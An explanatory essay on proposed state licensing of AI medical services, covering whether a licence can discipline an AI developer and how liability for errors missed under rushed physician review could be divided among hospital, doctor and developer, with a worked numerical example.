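Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. KSL reports that many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, attributes opposition mainly to health workers' fears for their income. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, as AI companies do in opening it up, but these interests don't show whether a particular system is safe.

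If a state licensed an AI, a company could also claim that the AI is a "practitioner licensed by law" under federal law. According to Technology Networks, Gerke reads those words as requiring a human, so Congress might have to change the law before an AI could qualify.

### Can a licence discipline software?

Unlike software, a doctor could lose her career if she lost her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants the Utah pilot suspended, objects that AI is a software application and not a licensed professional. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability".

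The objection is right about the software, but a licence could still discipline the company that sells it. A company that would lose its whole business after a serious failure has a reason to prevent one. Withdrawing the licence would also stop every copy of the AI at once, whereas suspending a careless doctor stops only that doctor. In that respect, the licence would work more like a permit to sell a product than a professional's licence.

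A company's incentives still differ from a doctor's. It can treat fines as a cost of doing business. If removing human review saves a company $5 million a year and regulators have a one-in-ten chance of detecting the resulting harm, a fine would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh the savings. A small company could also go bankrupt, and its founders could start another. A licensing law could reduce these risks by requiring insurance and by holding named executives responsible for concealing known dangers.

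Regulators would need to decide in advance how to withdraw a licence. They could suspend it automatically after a set number of serious errors. They could also require a new test after any major software update, since without one a company could replace a suspended system with a slightly altered version. They would need to tell other states about a withdrawal, as American medical boards do through a national database of disciplinary actions against doctors. Patients who relied on the service would also need another way to get their medicines, because stopping a dangerous AI could otherwise leave some of them without a blood thinner.

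Licensing an AI shouldn't end the liability of the people around it. A hospital still has to give a licensed surgeon a safe operating theatre, and it should still have to connect a licensed agent to the right records.

### Forty approvals an hour

A fairer rule would hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm with the time and information they had. Basile Njei of Yale, interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, says a human should act as an "orchestrator" who understands the work of both AI agents and human colleagues before making a decision. A senior surgeon can fairly answer for a trainee because she can watch him, correct him and refuse to let him operate. The same reasoning would make Doctronic's named physician responsible for a protocol that she wrote and could change, but much less responsible for one that the company wrote and published under her name.

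Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to review 40 of an agent's orders an hour, or one every 90 seconds, when a proper review takes four minutes. The agent is wrong 2% of the time, so 5,000 orders contain 100 errors. As in the earlier example, she catches 20% of errors when she hurries and would catch 70% with enough time.

| Review of 5,000 orders | Time needed | Errors caught | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
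| At 40 an hour | 125 hours | 20 | 80 |
| At four minutes each | 333 hours | 70 | 30 |

Of the 80 errors she misses, she would have caught 50 with enough time. The hospital chose her pace and saved 208 hours of a doctor's time, so it should answer for those 50. She would have missed the other 30 even with enough time. The developer should answer for them if they came from a defect in the agent, and the hospital should if it gave the agent the wrong records.

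The doctor should answer for errors she had a real chance to stop. If the screen showed that a patient was allergic to the drug and she approved it in two seconds, she can't blame the 90-second limit. She is also partly responsible if she could have held difficult cases for a colleague but never did.

The principle is harder to apply to one injured patient, because nobody can tell whether his injury came from one of the 50 errors or one of the 30. If he had to prove which, he might get nothing, even if everyone agreed that the system had failed him. The hospital should therefore compensate him first and then recover a share from the developer if the agent was defective. The hospital chose the agent and the doctor's workload, and it holds the logs that could show what went wrong.

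A doctor can also refuse to approve an irreversible order that she hasn't had time to read. If she signs it anyway, she takes on some of the responsibility. But if the hospital penalises doctors who fall below 40 approvals an hour, she has much less freedom to refuse, and the hospital should bear more of the liability for what she signs.
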